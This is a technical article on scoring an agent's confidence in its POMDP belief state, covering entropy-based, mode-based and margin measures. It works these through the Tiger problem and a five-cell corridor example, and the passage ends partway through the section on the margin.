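# Measuring an Agent's Confidence in Its Belief State: Entropy, Mode-Based and Rank-Based Scores

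## Belief states and what a confidence score should do

A belief state is a probability distribution over the possible states of an agent's world. An agent keeps one when it cannot observe the true state directly. For example, a robot with poor sensors keeps a distribution over its possible positions, and a trading system keeps one over possible market regimes. The agent is confident when most of the probability is on one possibility rather than spread over many. A confidence score expresses how concentrated the distribution is as a single number. A planner can use this number to decide whether to gather more information before acting, and a monitor (a component that watches a running agent and raises an alarm or blocks an action) can compare it with a threshold. Different scores sometimes rank the same beliefs differently, and a belief can score high on any of them and still be wrong.

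### Hidden states and the belief update

The usual formal setting is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) applied it to planning in artificial intelligence. The paper's opening example is a robot in a large office building that sometimes overshoots when it moves and sometimes mistakes a corridor for a corner. It might be almost certain that it is in the northeast corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor, with some chance that it is on the fifth. Expressing this belief requires a probability for each place, because a single best guess with a margin of error can't represent several separate possibilities.

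A POMDP has six parts:

- a set of states, one of which is the true state at any moment; this is the hidden state, because the agent cannot see it;
- a set of actions;
- a transition function T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a takes the world from state s to state s′;
- a reward function R(s, a), the expected immediate reward for taking action a in state s;
- a set of observations;
- an observation function O(s′, a, o), the probability that the agent observes o after action a has led to state s′.

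The belief, b, gives each state s a probability b(s), and these probabilities sum to 1. After every action and observation the agent computes a new belief in two steps. It predicts where the action has probably left the world, and then it corrects the prediction with Bayes' rule in the light of what it observed:

$$\bar b(s') = \sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s) \qquad\qquad b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\bar b(s')}{\sum_{s''} O(s'',a,o)\,\bar b(s'')}$$

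Kaelbling and her co-authors illustrate this with a corridor of four cells, where the agent can recognise only the third cell, its goal. It starts with probability one third on each of the other cells and tries to move east. It moves east nine times in ten and west otherwise, but stays where it is if a wall blocks the move. Prediction gives 0.067, 0.3, 0.333 and 0.3 for the four cells. The agent does not see the goal, so correction sets the third entry to zero and rescales the rest to 0.1, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. If it tries to move east again and still does not see the goal, the probabilities become 0.1, 0.164, 0 and 0.736. The update needs both steps. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, report that an earlier version of their algorithm mistakenly left out the prediction step, which gives wrong beliefs whenever actions can change the state.

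Kaelbling and her co-authors argue that an agent should keep the whole distribution, not just the most probable state, because it has to take its own uncertainty into account. A lost robot, for example, may do better to look for a landmark than to act on its best guess. The agent needs to keep only this distribution because, if it is computed properly, further details of past actions and observations add no information about the current state.

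### The Tiger problem

The same 1998 paper contains a much smaller example that researchers still use as a test case. An agent stands before two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. Opening the safe door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door gives −100. The agent may also listen, which gives −1 and identifies the tiger's door correctly with probability 0.85. Listening does not move the tiger, so the prediction step leaves the agent's belief unchanged and only the correction step alters it.

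The agent starts at 0.5 for each door. Suppose that it hears the tiger on the left. The new probability of "left" is

0.85 × 0.5 / (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.85.

If it listens again and hears the same thing, the probability becomes

0.85 × 0.85 / (0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15) = 0.7225 / 0.745 ≈ 0.970.

If the other door answers instead, the two reports cancel and the belief returns to 0.5. The expected reward for opening the right-hand door follows from each belief:

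| Reports heard | Probability that the tiger is on the left | Expected reward for opening the right-hand door |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | −45 |
| left | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| left, left | 0.970 | +6.7 |
| left, right | 0.5 | −45 |

These numbers fit the best long-run policy that Kaelbling and her co-authors computed, which is to keep listening until one side is two reports ahead. If listening is correct only 65% of the time, the agent needs a lead of five reports, which by the same arithmetic corresponds to a belief of about 0.957.

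Chattopadhayay and Halder use the Tiger problem to test agents built on large language models. They describe a typical failure in which an agent becomes certain of the wrong hypothesis after one informative observation, even though one observation in this problem justifies a confidence of at most 0.85.

### What a score should satisfy

Kaelbling and her co-authors give a practical reason to care about concentration. An agent whose probability sits almost entirely on one state can usually pick an action that suits the state it is in, whereas an agent in the middle of the range of possible beliefs cannot choose well and tends to earn less. A score that tracks this should meet three requirements. For a trustworthiness score, which rises as the belief concentrates on fewer states, they are:

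- the score is at its best when one state has all the probability;
- it is at its worst when all n states are equally likely, each with probability 1/n;
- it stays the same when someone relabels the states, that is, when the same probabilities change places among them.

*Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) notes that listing requirements before choosing a measure is standard practice, although its axioms apply to distributions over probability distributions, not beliefs over states. The two-outcome version is familiar from decision trees, where an "impurity function" measures how mixed a group of cases is. *Asymmetric Impurity Functions, Class Weighting, and Optimal Splits for Binary Classification Trees* (2019) states the classic conditions: a maximum only at probability 1/2, minima only at 0 and 1, and symmetry between the two outcomes.

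Some work also constrains the shape of the score between these extremes. *Myopic Policy Bounds for Information Acquisition POMDPs* (2016) requires an uncertainty function to be concave, which means that a blend of two beliefs is at least as uncertain as the two are on average. So when the agent's model is right, observing cannot raise the expected uncertainty. For example, if the Tiger agent's belief is 0.85, its next report agrees with probability 0.745 and raises the belief to 0.970, or disagrees with probability 0.255 and lowers it to 0.5. The probability-weighted average of the two resulting beliefs is still 0.85, so a concave uncertainty score cannot rise on average. It does rise when the report disagrees, about one time in four, so a monitor should not treat every fall in confidence as a fault.

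The relabelling requirement makes a score portable, since nobody has to specify what the states mean, but the score then ignores which states hold the probability. It therefore can't reflect how far apart the likely states are or how dangerous they are. The office robot gets the same score whether it is unsure between the fourth floor and the seventh or between two adjacent spots in one corridor. It also gets the same score if one of the two candidate places is the top of a staircase.

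Researchers who want that information have to reintroduce the labels. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) splits a classifier's uncertainty into one contribution per class, which shows users where the doubt lies. The decision-tree paper questions the symmetry condition itself, with a proof that an asymmetric function is in many cases equivalent to a symmetric one with weights on the classes. For beliefs over states, this means a designer who cares more about some states than others can keep a symmetric score and supply the weights separately, but those weights have to come from outside the belief.

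A designer may also score untrustworthiness, which rises as the belief spreads over more states. This score equals one minus trustworthiness only if the designer defines it that way, and that definition makes sense when the trustworthiness score runs between 0 and 1. Entropy, the average of −log₂ b(s) under the belief, can exceed 1. It is 2 bits for four equally likely states, so subtracting it from one gives −1. Dividing entropy by its maximum value first keeps the result between 0 and 1. Trustworthiness and untrustworthiness scores built on different features of the belief need not add up to one.

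### Four questions in one

"Can this belief be trusted?" is really several questions, and a belief can pass on one and fail on another. ("Trust" here concerns an agent's own belief about its world and not its trust in another agent, which is the subject of *Learning to Trust* (2025), on how far to rely on someone else's suggestions, and of *On the Trust and Trust Modelling for the Future Fully-Connected Digital World* (2021), where entropy expresses doubt about whether another agent will cooperate.)

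How concentrated a belief is depends only on the shape of the distribution. The Tiger agent's belief is more concentrated when it gives one door a 0.970 probability of hiding the tiger than when it gives that door 0.85, wherever the tiger actually is.

A belief is more correct the more probability it assigns to the true state. When two reports agree, both are wrong about 3% of the time, and the agent then holds a concentrated belief in the wrong door even though it reasoned correctly.

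*Model Validation of Agentic AI Systems* (Dixon, 2026) describes calibration as a long-run property, meaning that events to which the agent gives probability p should happen in a proportion p of cases. A single belief therefore cannot show whether an agent is calibrated. In the Tiger problem, an agent that never listens and always answers 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, but its answer is useless for choosing a door. An agent that does listen can easily be overconfident. If it assumes that its hearing is right 85% of the time when the real figure is 60%, two agreeing reports raise its belief to 0.970, when the correct value is 0.692.

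Calibration thus depends on the agent's model of its world. Kaelbling and her co-authors state that the belief gives the true probabilities of the states because the update uses a correct model of transitions and observations. Bad observations alone need not harm calibration. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) proves that a human whose assistant can tamper with what the human sees can still form calibrated beliefs, provided that the human knows how the game works and what policy the assistant follows. Without this knowledge, a belief can be concentrated but badly calibrated. Under the uncertainty measures of *On the QUEST for Uncertainty Quantification via Highest Density Regions* (2026), which apply to an agent's uncertainty about a model's parameters, the more confident agent is by definition less uncertain, however badly calibrated its predictions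 are.

Whether a belief is safe to act on depends on what each action leads to in each state. At a belief of 0.85, opening the right-hand door has an expected reward of −6.5 with the original penalty of 100. *Deceptive Kernel Function on Observations of Discrete POMDP* (Zhang and Zhu, 2020) uses a milder version with a penalty of 20, which raises the expected reward to +5.5. Any score computed from the shape of the belief is the same in both cases.

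Work on safety therefore starts by specifying the states to avoid. *Verification of indefinite-horizon POMDPs* (Bork, Junges and colleagues, 2020) checks whether the probability of ever reaching a bad state stays below a given limit. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) requires this probability to be zero. Whether that holds depends only on which states have nonzero probability in the belief state, so a state with probability 0.001 restricts the agent as much as one with probability 0.5.

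### Internal and external scores

A program can compute an internal score from the belief alone, so the score is available while the agent runs. An external score compares the belief with the true state, so it is available only in tests where someone knows that state. Dixon's validation framework uses both kinds. Entropy is an internal score, and the Brier score is an external one. The Brier score adds up, over all states, the squared difference between the probability that the agent gave the state and the outcome (1 for the true state, 0 for every other). A lower Brier score is better.

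If the Tiger agent assigns probability 0.85 to the tiger being on the left, its Brier score is 0.15² + 0.15² = 0.045 if the tiger is on the left and 0.85² + 0.85² = 1.445 if it is on the right. An internal score is the same in both cases because the belief is the same.

Calibration connects the two sorts of score. If 0.85 is the right probability, the Brier score will average 0.85 × 0.045 + 0.15 × 1.445 = 0.255. The agent can calculate the same number without seeing the tiger, as one minus the sum of its squared probabilities (1 − 0.7225 − 0.0225). This internal score is therefore a forecast of the external one, assuming the agent's probabilities are right. When they are wrong, the forecast is off, and the agent cannot detect this from its belief alone.

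An internal score also loses the history behind the belief. Twenty reports that split ten and ten leave the Tiger agent at 0.5, where it began. If the hearing is right 85% of the time, an even split has a probability of roughly 1 in 4,800, so anyone who saw the reports would suspect that the hearing is less accurate than that, but the belief doesn't record the split. This loss doesn't matter for choosing an action under a correct model, but a monitor that checks whether the model is correct would need the reports as well. Dixon points to a related fault that better inference cannot repair, which is that beliefs can be consistent with one another and still mislead if the list of states leaves out a distinction that matters.

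### Two beliefs for later use

The Tiger problem is too small to show how scores differ. With two states, any concave score that meets the three requirements gets steadily better as the larger probability rises from 0.5 to 1, so all such scores put two-state beliefs in the same order. Disagreement needs at least three states. Two beliefs about a robot's position in a corridor of five cells will serve as the standing example:

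- **A** = (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0)
- **B** = (0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1)

Both beliefs can arise from a single observation by a robot that starts with no idea where it is. Belief A results if the robot has a perfect door detector, the detector fires, and only cells 1 and 2 have doors. Belief B results if the robot instead has a noisy position sensor that reads "cell 1", where the sensor names the right cell with probability 0.6 and each wrong cell with probability 0.1. With belief A, the robot has ruled out three cells but cannot choose between the other two, whereas with belief B it clearly favours cell 1 but has ruled out nothing.

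## Entropy as a measure of untrustworthiness

Entropy is the most common untrustworthiness score for a belief. Its building block is surprisal, which measures how unexpected a single state would be.

### From surprisal to entropy

The surprisal of a state s is −log₂ b(s), in bits. A state with probability 1 has a surprisal of 0 bits, one with probability 1/2 has 1 bit, and one with probability 1/4 has 2 bits. Because of the logarithm, the surprisals of independent facts add. If a robot gives probability 1/2 to being on the fourth floor and, independently, 1/4 to being at the east end, the two together have probability 1/8 and a surprisal of 1 + 2 = 3 bits.

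The surprisal of the true state is an external score. Chattopadhayay and Halder compute it at every step of their tests, using its other common name, negative log-likelihood. When a belief rules out the true state, surprisal penalizes it more heavily than the Brier score does. Suppose the corridor robot holds belief A, (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0), but is really in cell 3. The belief's Brier score is 1.5, and the worst possible score is 2. Its surprisal is infinite, and one such case makes the average surprisal over a whole test infinite.

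A running agent does not know which state is true, but it can average the surprisals of all the states, weighting each by its probability. This average is the Shannon entropy:

$$H(b) = -\sum_{s} b(s)\,\log_2 b(s)$$

States with probability 0 add nothing to the sum. In the Tiger problem, a belief of 0.85 that the tiger is on the left has a surprisal of 0.234 bits if that is right and 2.737 bits if it is wrong, so its entropy is 0.85 × 0.234 + 0.15 × 2.737 = 0.610 bits. For the two corridor beliefs:

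- H(A) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 bit
- H(B) = 0.6 × 0.737 + 4 × 0.1 × 3.322 = 1.771 bits

By entropy, belief B = (0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) is less trustworthy than belief A. Entropy is an average of surprisal, and B's surprisal is sometimes lower than A's. Belief B gives cell 1 a probability of 0.6, so when the robot is there, the surprisal is 0.737 bits, below belief A's minimum of 1 bit. Belief B still has the higher entropy because in the remaining four cases in ten the surprisal is 3.322 bits.

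Entropy is a forecast of surprisal, just as one minus the sum of squared probabilities is a forecast of the Brier score. The forecast can be badly off when the agent's model is wrong. For example, a Tiger agent that overestimates its hearing holds a belief of 0.970 after two agreeing reports, when the correct value is 0.692. Its entropy is 0.195 bits, but its average surprisal is 0.692 × 0.044 + 0.308 × 5.049, or about 1.58 bits, which is eight times the forecast and worse than the 1 bit of an agent that never listened.

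### Normalisation and the effective number of states

The maximum entropy for n states is log₂ n. Dividing by this maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives a trustworthiness score:

$$\text{confidence}(b) = 1 - \frac{H(b)}{\log_2 n}$$

With five cells, log₂ n is 2.322. Belief A therefore has a confidence of 0.569 and belief B a confidence of 0.237.

Another way to make entropy readable is to compute the effective number of states, 2 to the power H, which is the number of equally likely states that would have the same entropy. It is 2 for belief A and 3.41 for belief B. *InfoChess* (2026) presents a game where players must infer the position of the opponent's hidden king. Its less sophisticated agents treat all the squares they cannot see as equally likely, so their entropy is the logarithm of the number of hidden squares. With entropy in bits, the effective number of states is therefore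 the number of hidden squares.

The designer's choice of state list affects the two scores differently. The table compares four lists for a robot that is still uncertain between the same two cells.

| List of states | n | Entropy (bits) | Effective number of states | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only cells 1 and 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| The original five cells | 5 | 1 | 2 | 0.569 |
| The five cells and 95 more with probability 0 | 100 | 1 | 2 | 0.849 |
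| The five cells, each split into two equal halves | 10 | 2 | 4 | 0.398 |

Adding impossible states raises the confidence from 0.569 to 0.849, although the robot has learned nothing. Splitting the map into finer states lowers the confidence, which falls towards 0 as the splitting is repeated. The effective number of states does not change when impossible states are added, but it does change when states are split. A threshold on normalised entropy is therefore valid only for the list of states it was chosen for.

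This also matters within a single system. *Energy-Efficient Risk-Constrained Adaptive Semantic Communications Under Uncertain Adversarial Threats* (Fallahreyhani, Azmi and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller for a wireless image link that may be under attack. The controller receives an image classifier's confidence, computed with the formula above, and the normalised entropy of a belief over four attack modes. With the 100 image classes used in the experiments, an even tie between two classes gives a confidence of 0.849, while an even tie between two attack modes gives only 0.5 on the same scale. The controller also receives the attack belief itself, so it does not depend on the entropy alone.

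Sometimes n is a setting. *Decision-Aware Uncertainty Evaluation of Vision-Language Model-Based Early Action Anticipation for Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) evaluates models that predict what a person is about to do from the first part of a video. It takes the K highest-scoring predictions, rescales their scores to sum to 1 and divides the entropy by log K. In the corridor example, the choice of K can reverse which belief has the higher confidence. With K = 5, belief A has a confidence of 0.569 and belief B has 0.237. With K = 2, belief A becomes an even tie with a confidence of 0, while belief B loses the three cells that made it so uncertain and becomes (0.857, 0.143), with a confidence of 0.408.

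The same paper cautions against treating low entropy as the goal. A very flat distribution makes it hard to choose an action, but a very concentrated one after only part of the video risks committing the robot too early. Other designs equate low entropy with reliability. In the simulated search task of *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), agents exchange beliefs about a target's location and give more weight to messages from senders whose beliefs have lower entropy. If the weight is 1/H, a Tiger agent that has heard two agreeing reports counts about three times as much as one that has heard a single report. The weight depends only on the sender's belief, so it would be the same if the agent's hearing were worse than it assumed.

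### Why entropy can rise

Entropy is concave, so under a correct model an observation cannot raise it on average, although a single observation can. In *Smoother Entropy for Active State Trajectory Estimation and Obfuscation in POMDPs*, Molloy and Nair (2021) call the entropy after one particular observation the pointwise entropy. They call its average over all the observations that the agent might receive the conditional entropy.

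The Tiger problem shows the difference. An agent that has heard "left" twice has a belief of 0.970 and an entropy of 0.195 bits. It listens once more:

| Next report | Probability of this report | New belief in "left" | New entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| left | 0.829 | 0.995 | 0.049 |
| right | 0.171 | 0.85 | 0.610 |

The average new entropy is 0.829 × 0.049 + 0.171 × 0.610 = 0.145 bits, down from 0.195. But about one time in six a contrary report arrives, and the entropy more than triples to 0.610 bits. This increase isn't a fault, because the agent was by chance slightly too sure and the new report has corrected it.

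A monitor can still learn from how often such rises occur. If the agent's hearing is right only 60% of the time, a contrary report follows two agreeing ones with probability 0.46 instead of 0.17. A monitor could detect this difference over a few dozen trials, but a single rise is compatible with either probability.

Actions can raise entropy too, because the prediction step of the belief update often spreads probability out. In the four-cell corridor of Kaelbling and her co-authors, the first prediction step raises the entropy from 1.585 to 1.831 bits, and the correction step then lowers it to 1.369 bits. A monitor that reads the score between the two steps records a rise just before the agent becomes more certain. In the Tiger problem, opening a door starts a new round with the tiger placed at random, which returns the entropy to its maximum of 1 bit.

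Entropy that stays constant can be a clearer warning than entropy that rises. In the Tiger problem, the first report always lowers the entropy from 1 bit to 0.610 bits, whichever side it indicates. When Chattopadhayay and Halder switched off the correction step in 25 trial episodes, the entropy stayed at 1 bit throughout, and in 23 of the episodes the agent was still listening when time ran out. This was a small test of a deliberate fault, but the constant entropy follows from the arithmetic.

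### The present state and the whole path

The entropy of a belief concerns where the world is now. It leaves out how the world got there, and some users care about the whole path. In surveillance, as Molloy and Nair point out, it can matter where a target came from and which points it visited. They measure this with the smoother entropy, the entropy of the entire sequence of states given all observations and actions:

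$$H(X_0, X_1, \dots, X_T \mid \text{all observations and actions})$$

The name comes from smoothing algorithms, which use later observations to revise estimates of earlier states.

Three small cases show how far the two entropies can diverge:

- A robot is in one of two equally likely cells, never moves and receives no observations. After ten steps the entropy of its present position is 1 bit. The entropy of its path is also 1 bit, because the starting cell settles everything.
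- A robot jumps at random to one of two cells at each of ten steps, and nobody observes it. The entropy of its present position is again 1 bit, but the entropy of its path is 10 bits.
- A robot arrives at a known charging dock by one of two equally likely corridors. The entropy of its present position is 0, but the entropy of its path is 1 bit.

Adding up the entropies of the separate moments still ignores the links between successive states, the fault that Molloy and Nair find in earlier measures. Over ten steps, the sum is 10 bits both for the robot that never moves and for the robot that jumps at random. An agent that minimises this sum may choose actions that make the state move very randomly. An agent that maximises it to hide its path may still be exposed, because an observer who locates it at a few moments may be able to reconstruct the rest.

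Earlier researchers had mostly dismissed the smoother entropy as too hard to optimise. Molloy and Nair prove that an agent can minimise or maximise it by planning over ordinary belief states, with the concave cost functions that standard solvers need. The smoother entropy matters when a monitor needs to know about the past, because the entropy of the current belief can be low when the robot reaches the dock even if the monitor doesn't know whether it passed through a forbidden corridor on the way.

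### Gini impurity and Rényi entropies

Some measures related to Shannon entropy weight large and small probabilities differently. One is Gini impurity, which is one minus the sum of the squared probabilities and is also used to predict the Brier score. It equals the probability that two states drawn independently from the belief will differ. Gini impurity is 0.5 for belief A and 0.6 for belief B, which gives the same order as Shannon entropy.

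Rényi entropies form a whole family, with a setting α, the order, that is at least 0:

$$H_\alpha(b) = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\log_2 \sum_s b(s)^\alpha$$

At order 0, only the number of states with nonzero probability matters. As the order α approaches 1, the formula approaches Shannon entropy, and at order 2 it is a rescaled version of Gini impurity. Higher orders depend increasingly on the largest probability, and the limit depends only on that probability. This limit is the min-entropy, −log₂ b_max.

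| Order α | Belief A (bits) | Belief B (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.322 |
| 1 (Shannon) | 1 | 1.771 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.322 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.981 |
| infinite (min-entropy) | 1 | 0.737 |

Belief A scores 1 bit at every order because its two possible cells are equally likely. Belief B drops below 1 bit between orders 3 and 4. By choosing an order, a designer therefore decides how much weight to give belief B's four unlikely cells relative to the clearly most likely one.

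### Rewarding an agent for reducing entropy

Designers also use entropy to influence an agent's behaviour, by rewarding it for becoming more certain. The ordinary reward of a POMDP cannot do this directly because it depends on the state and the action, so its expected value under a belief is a weighted average over the states. If the reward is the same whichever state the agent is certain of, the average is the same when the agent is uncertain.

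Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues, in *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards* (2010), therefore let the reward depend on the belief itself. They call the resulting model a ρPOMDP, after the Greek letter for its reward function. Their main example of such a reward is

$$\rho(b) = \log_2 n + \sum_s b(s)\log_2 b(s) = \log_2 n - H(b)$$

This reward is 0 when all states are equally likely and log₂ n when the agent is certain. It is 1.322 for belief A and 0.551 for belief B. The paper illustrates the need for such a reward with a search for a hidden object. An agent can work out where the object is without seeing it, by visiting every other location. A reward based only on the current state and action cannot reflect that success unless the state also records the agent's whole history, which makes the number of states explode.

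Many existing planning algorithms require the value function, the best total reward that the agent can expect from each belief, to be convex. Araya-López and colleagues prove that it stays convex if the belief reward is convex, as negative entropy is. The algorithms also need a piecewise-linear reward, so the paper approximates the curved reward from below with a set of tangent planes. The usual error bound fails for entropy because its slope becomes infinite as a probability approaches 0, but the paper derives another bound under mild assumptions. It also mentions a simpler reward, the distance of the belief from the uniform belief. With Euclidean distance, this reward ranks beliefs by certainty in the same order as Gini impurity.

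Araya-López and colleagues defend rewarding certainty directly because designers sometimes separate gathering information from using it. In surveillance or exploration, for instance, nobody knows in advance what the agent will find or what the right response will be. They accept that one can argue that information is only a means to an end. The Tiger agent, for example, already listens before it opens a door, with no reward for certainty, because opening the wrong door carries a large penalty.

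This separation means the designer has to choose a weight for entropy. Suppose a Tiger agent looks only one step ahead, loses 1 point each time it listens and gains a fixed number of points for each bit of entropy it expects to remove. Listening removes an average of 0.390 bits from a belief of 0.5, 0.209 bits from 0.85 and 0.050 bits from 0.970. At 5 points per bit, the agent listens until one side is two reports ahead, which happens to match the best policy for the original problem. At 2 points per bit it never listens, and at 25 it keeps listening at 0.970. This calculation leaves out the 100-point penalty for meeting the tiger, so the weight has to reflect it.

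When an agent's actions affect only how well it observes the hidden state, and not the state itself, entropy can serve as the whole objective. Rezaeian, Vo and Evans (2010), in *The Optimal Observability of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, study systems of this kind, such as a radar that selects its next waveform. The best policy minimises the long-run average entropy of the belief. They prefer entropy to an earlier cost function that was also zero at certainty, because the earlier one did not measure information.

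Where actions can do harm, designers usually combine the two kinds of reward. Shen and How (2019), in *Active Perception in Adversarial Scenarios using Maximum Entropy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, simulate a checkpoint where an agent must find out whether an approaching stranger is neutral or hostile. The agent can give a hand signal, use a loudspeaker or set off a flare bang, and watches whether the stranger stops. Its reward is −H(b) + r(s, a). The first term favours actions that separate the two hypotheses, and the second discourages actions that could endanger a neutral person.

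In the same paper, the agent tries to be certain about the stranger, but it also maximises a separate entropy, that of its own policy (its distribution over actions). A high policy entropy makes the agent harder to predict and therefore harder for an adversary to exploit.

A reward of −H(b) favors certainty whether or not it is justified. An agent with a correct model can expect to become more certain only by learning something, but an agent with a wrong model can get the reward by reading too much into weak evidence. This is a practical concern in Shen and How's problem, where hostile strangers may imitate neutral ones. Their training therefore covers adversaries with varying degrees of rationality and deceptiveness, although the belief update uses a single average model of them. Too few samples can also make a planner's entropy estimate too low, so *Increasing the Value of Information During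 Planning in Uncertain Environments* (2024) requires a minimum number of samples before its planner relies fully on an estimated entropy reduction.

### Entropy as a control signal in a shared-control robot

In *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks*, Genua, Tabasso and colleagues (2026) use normalised entropy to decide how much control a robot arm takes from its human operator. The operator steers the arm with a game controller to pick objects out of a container. The hidden state is which of six objects the operator wants. The system starts by giving each object the same probability, then updates the probabilities from the operator's gaze and the direction of the commanded motion.

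The normalised entropy, Ĥ = H/log n, then sets the balance between two aims. For the position of the arm, p, the controller minimises a cost of the form

$$\hat H\,\lVert p - p_{\text{human}}\rVert^2 + (1-\hat H)\sum_i b(g_i)\,\lVert p - g_i\rVert^2$$

where p_human is the position that the operator commands and g_i is the position of object i. When the system has no idea what the operator wants, Ĥ is 1 and the arm simply follows the operator. As the belief concentrates, the arm moves towards the likely object by itself.

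In a study with 20 participants, operators took 4.4 seconds on average to pick up an object with the new system, compared with 11.2 and 24.7 seconds with two existing methods that shift control according to distance. They also moved the joysticks less. They did not rate the new system significantly better than the faster existing method on any question about control, predictability or workload. The study does not isolate the contribution of the entropy signal, because it compared complete systems and neither existing method infers the operator's intention from gaze.

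The formula can also give the same weight to two very different beliefs, which the average times do not show. Suppose that two of the six objects are equally likely and the rest have been ruled out. The entropy is 1 bit and Ĥ is 0.387, so the robot's own aim receives a weight of 0.613. That aim is the average position of the two objects, so the cost function pulls the arm towards the empty space between them. A belief that gives one object a probability of about 0.84 and spreads the remainder evenly over the other five also has an entropy of 1 bit. The robot therefore takes the same share of control in both cases, although it has a good idea of where to go only in the second. Genua and colleagues leave using the belief itself instead of its entropy to future work.

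## Measures based on the most probable state

The shared-control robot gave the same weight to an even tie between two objects and to a belief with one clear favourite, because both have an entropy of 1 bit. The largest probability is 0.5 in the tie and about 0.84 in the other belief. The most probable state is called the mode of the belief, and its probability is b_max. Mode-based scores either use only b_max or compare the other states with the mode.

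### The chance that the best guess is right

An agent that has to name a single state does best to name the mode, its most probable state. If its belief is right, the guess is correct with probability b_max, the probability of the mode, and wrong with probability 1 − b_max. b_max is 0.5 for belief A = (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0) and 0.6 for belief B = (0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1). By this measure, belief B is more trustworthy than belief A, which reverses the order given by entropy.

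The quantity 1 − b_max is also a distance between distributions. The total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. To measure how far a belief is from certainty in its mode, compare it with a belief that gives the mode probability 1. The mode's own entry differs by 1 − b_max, and the other entries together differ by the same amount, so the distance is

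$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1-b_{\max}) + (1-b_{\max})\big] = 1-b_{\max}$$

Total variation distance is also the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. An agent that treats its best guess as certain therefore misstates the probability of any event by at most 1 − b_max. With belief B, the worst case is the event "not in cell 1", which gets probability 0 instead of 0.4.

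Zamir and Moses (2020) consider a condition that should hold whenever an agent takes a certain action. In *Probably Approximately Knowing*, they prove that the agent's average belief in the condition when it acts equals the probability that the condition holds when it acts. If the condition is "the true state is my best guess", the average b_max when the agent acts equals the proportion of actions that rest on a correct guess. The theorem assumes that the agent's beliefs follow from a correct model. It also needs an independence assumption, which can fail when the agent chooses its action partly at random.

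Their example shows that an agent's average belief can be high even though it sometimes acts with a belief of 0. Alice sends Bob two messages asking him to fire when she does, and each message has a 0.1 chance of getting lost. Bob fires if he receives at least one message, and he sends back a yes or a no, which may also get lost. Alice fires whatever happens. Her belief that Bob is firing is 1 after a yes (probability 0.891), 0.99 after silence (0.1) and 0 after a no (0.009). Her average belief is 0.99, which equals the probability that they fire together. Yet in nine cases out of a thousand, Alice fires although she is certain that Bob will not. A threshold on her belief at each firing would catch those cases, which a check on the average would miss.

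The costs of acting determine where such a threshold should lie. For a Tiger agent that looks only one step ahead, opening the door that is probably safe is better than listening when

10 b_max − 100 (1 − b_max) > −1, or b_max > 0.9.

This is the threshold in MIT's lecture notes *Discrete partially observable domains* (2025). If the penalty is 20 instead of 100, the same calculation gives 0.633.

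### Min-entropy and the value of another observation

Min-entropy, the limit of the Rényi entropies as their order goes to infinity, is the surprisal of the mode, −log₂ b_max. It depends only on b_max and falls as b_max rises, so both measures rank beliefs by confidence in the same order.

The measure is common in computer security, where the hidden state is a secret and the belief is an attacker's. In that field b_max is called vulnerability, the chance of guessing the secret in one try. *Quantitative Information Flow* (2010) defines one measure of a program's leak as the drop in min-entropy once the attacker has seen the output. *Quantitative Security Analysis for Multi-threaded Programs* (2013) explains the preference for this measure by comparing two programs that handle a 64-bit secret. The first outputs the entire secret in about one run in eight and otherwise reveals very little. The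 second always outputs the last 9 bits. An attacker with a single guess succeeds more than one time in eight against the first program, but only with probability 2⁻⁵⁵ against the second. Yet the second program leaks more according to measures based on Shannon entropy. *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) reports a result by Smith that ordering leaks by min-entropy is in general unrelated to ordering them by Shannon entropy.

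A robot that must commit to one action is in a similar position to an attacker with one guess, but b_max is a poor guide to whether the robot should observe again before acting. Suppose a Tiger agent has heard one report and has a belief of 0.85. A second report changes b_max to either 0.970 or 0.5, but its average is still 0.85 because the report cannot improve the guess. If it agrees with the first, the agent makes the same guess as before, and if it disagrees, the two states are tied. Entropy still falls by an average of 0.209 bits. The expected b_max rises only when the agent plans two reports ahead. It is then 0.939, the probability that the majority of three reports is right. A planner that looks one step ahead and values only b_max would therefore assign no value to a second report, although the best policy for this problem is to listen until one side leads by two reports.

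Min-entropy does even worse here, because its average rises from 0.234 to 0.288 bits after the second report. A reward for low min-entropy would therefore discourage the agent from listening even if listening carried no penalty. The average can rise because min-entropy, unlike 1 − b_max, is not concave. Security researchers avoid this problem in their definition of conditional min-entropy by averaging b_max over the possible observations before taking the logarithm.

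### The margin over the runner-up

The margin is b_max minus the second-largest probability. It is 0 for belief A and 0.5 for belief B. With two states, it equals 2b_max − 1 and so adds no information beyond b_max. With more states, it can distinguish beliefs with the same b_max. For example, (0.6, 0.4, 0, 0, 0) has the same b_max as belief B, but a margin of only 0.2.

A small margin means that a little contrary evidence can change the best guess. For a static state, the runner-up overtakes the mode when an observation is more likely under the runner-up by a factor greater than the ratio of the mode's probability to the runner-up's. That ratio is 1.5 for (0.6, 0.4, 0, 0, 0) and 6 for belief B. The position sensor that produced belief B is six times as likely to read "cell 2" in cell 2 as in cell 1. If that is its next reading, the belief becomes (0.4, 0.4, 0.067, 0.067, 0.067), a tie between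 cells 1 and 2.

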